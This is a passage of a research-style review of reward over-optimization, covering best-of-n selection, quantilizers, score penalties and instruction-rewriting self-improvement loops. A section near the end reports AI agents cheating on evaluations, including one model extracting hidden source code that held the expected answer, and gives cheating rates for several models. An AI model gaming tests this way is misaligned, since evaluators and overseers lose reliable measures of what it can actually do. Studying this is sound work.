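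In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when selection by a reward model becomes too strict. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality and trained other reward models on its preferences. As the number of candidate answers, n, grows, the score of the selected answer keeps rising, but its true quality often rises and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization.

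Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give an example that can be solved exactly. Scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true quality is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that its maximum is 1. Quality therefore improves with the score up to x = 12/13 and then drops to zero. The highest of n scores has the density n·xⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the true quality over this density gives

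n / (C(n + 12)(n + 13)), where C ≈ 0.0294

The table compares this with a quantilizer that has the same limit, q = 1/n.

| n | Average score, best-of-n | True quality, best-of-n | True quality, quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The best quantilizer, with q around 0.135, reaches 0.80, and the best n reaches 0.68. At n = 1,000, both rules are nearly useless and do worse than a single random answer. Choosing the right strictness therefore matters much more here than choosing between the two rules.

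### Randomizing the pick or stopping sooner

Khalaf and colleagues tested two randomized versions of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n returns each of the n answers with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1.0 is chosen over one that scores 0.9 about 73% of the time. At λ = 0 all answers are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples at random and then keeps the best one, so only the strictness of the selection is random.

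In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They then reversed the scoring at the top of the range, so that among the highest-scoring summaries a better summary got a lower score. Even when this affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more.

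A second experiment used reward models with real errors. An established reward model served as the measure of true quality, and much smaller models learned from 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, with a quarter of the labels corrupted in some runs. Each small model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. Where true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ stayed at the peak. Ordinary best-of-n with a suitable n also avoided the fall, so the benefit didn't depend on randomizing among the answers. When a reward model disagreed with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which picks an answer at random.

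Finding the right λ or n this way requires true scores for a sample of answers. Someone who has those scores can stop at the n where true quality peaks. The experiments used small, old models, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, which would make the tuning easy. They state it for any bounded measure of true quality, but it fails for some. Suppose the only good answers are those scoring between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 9% of the time for n = 1, 71% for n = 25, 6% for n = 500 and almost always for n = 100,000. The theorem does hold if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases, the usual picture of over-optimization.

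### Correcting the score instead

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, kept exact selection but changed the score. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the score and returned the answer with the highest adjusted score. This penalty resembles shrinking estimates more strongly for novel designs.

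They drew n answers per question, with n up to 512, from a language model with 3 billion parameters and checked whether the selected answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct at the best n and at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
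| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The corrected score did better than the reward model alone at every point in the table. In one example, a long, incorrect solution to a word problem ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th after the penalty. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with n, but the table shows a small drop at the end, from 82.6% to 81.1%.

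On the two harder sets, the penalty worked best without the reward model. Selection then favors the most typical answers, much as a quantilizer relies on its base distribution, but without a random draw. This would fail if the typical answers were bad. The penalty network was trained only on arithmetic problems, so its success on BigBench-Hard is encouraging, though all three tests used the same small language model.

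Yu and colleagues also compare their method with a randomized one that Audrey Huang and her co-authors proposed in 2025. It samples answers so that the selected ones stay statistically close to the model's ordinary output. Yu and colleagues report that it prevents the decline at large n, but for most models and scorers it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They think it is too conservative because it penalizes every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is wrong about it.

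### Loops that keep their own best revision

Many AI systems now improve themselves by proposing a change, testing it on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this with language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions of its instructions, and the loop scores them on n selection items, usually the same ones every round. They also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection.

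Their formula for the expected overstatement of the best version's gain is

(1 − h) × σ × κ

This is the same calculation as for the 1,000 designs. σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round, h corresponds to the factor k, and κ is the average maximum of four standard normal draws, 1.03. The formula assumes fresh selection items. Reusing items adds an error it omits, because the current instruction was selected on those items partly by luck.

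If measurement errors are independent, the formula also implies that a rewrite is worth accepting only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects and e is the standard deviation of the errors. In a pilot on TREC, a task of sorting questions into 50 categories, later rewrites had a mean effect of −9.4 points with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the noise variance is 0.1 per item, which is within the observed range, the threshold is about 12 points with 16 items and under 1 point with 256.

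Hu and Tang compared four acceptance rules over whole runs, in a study whose design and hypotheses they had fixed in advance:

- Greedy acceptance keeps the best-scoring version if it beats the current one at all.
- A McNemar test keeps it only if the improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level.
- A Bayes gate keeps the version with the highest expected true gain, using estimates of μ and s from a pilot, if both that gain and the measured one are positive.
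- Select-then-confirm picks the winner on half of the items and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.

None of these rules randomizes, so the study can't show whether randomizing helps. The stricter rules didn't help. With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points of held-out accuracy below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though chance could explain both gaps. The McNemar test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC with the two models tried, because it rejected too many real improvements.

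One possible reason is that greedy acceptance on reused items is already strict. If the current instruction scored 10 points too high by luck, a new version has to be 10 points better, or get an equally lucky score, to replace it. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this but didn't isolate the cause.

More evaluation data improved the choice on some tasks. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. On arithmetic, it made no clear difference. Drawing new items every round didn't improve the final result in the one setting tested, which had only three runs.

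More data per candidate did not help GEPA, an existing tool for optimizing instructions, either. After 2,250 evaluations, it had found 91 candidates when each was scored on 16 validation items and 9 when each was scored on 256. The real gain on TREC was about the same, 18.5 and 19.0 points, so a noisy score can work as well as a precise one when it allows ten times more search.

Fresh data had a much clearer effect on the gains the loops reported. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. A planner could likewise re-score the old and new designs on weather years not used in the optimization.

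The results also give a reason to doubt that picking a rewrite at random would work in these loops. After the first round, the average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. A random pick would have to be limited to versions that had already passed some test, which Hu and Tang didn't try.

### How readily current systems exploit a score

The flaws in these experiments were mostly small errors that selection happened to favor, but current AI agents also look for ways around a test. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers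 none of these figures robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1% on Gray Swan's tests, so the rate depends heavily on the test as well as the model.

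Rates like these matter to anyone who would use an AI system's own proposals as the base distribution. Suppose every cheating proposal scores higher than all the others. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, which samples from the top tenth by score, would then return a cheat in 8% of draws if 0.8% of the proposals cheat, in 41% if 4.1% do, and every time if 11% do.

### The missing test on a planning model

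None of these experiments had an AI planner optimize an energy or infrastructure model. The closest work is a 2017 paper on robot control by Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch. According to Carey, they independently arrived at a form of quantilization for planning with a learned model of the world, where the flawed score is the performance the model predicts. They didn't examine in much detail why it worked.

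The closest infrastructure case is wind farm design with learned wake models, but the researchers optimized as far as their search allowed and never drew a layout at random. A direct test would randomly draw several layouts from those a wake network ranks highest, then re-score them and the top-ranked one with Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) simulations.
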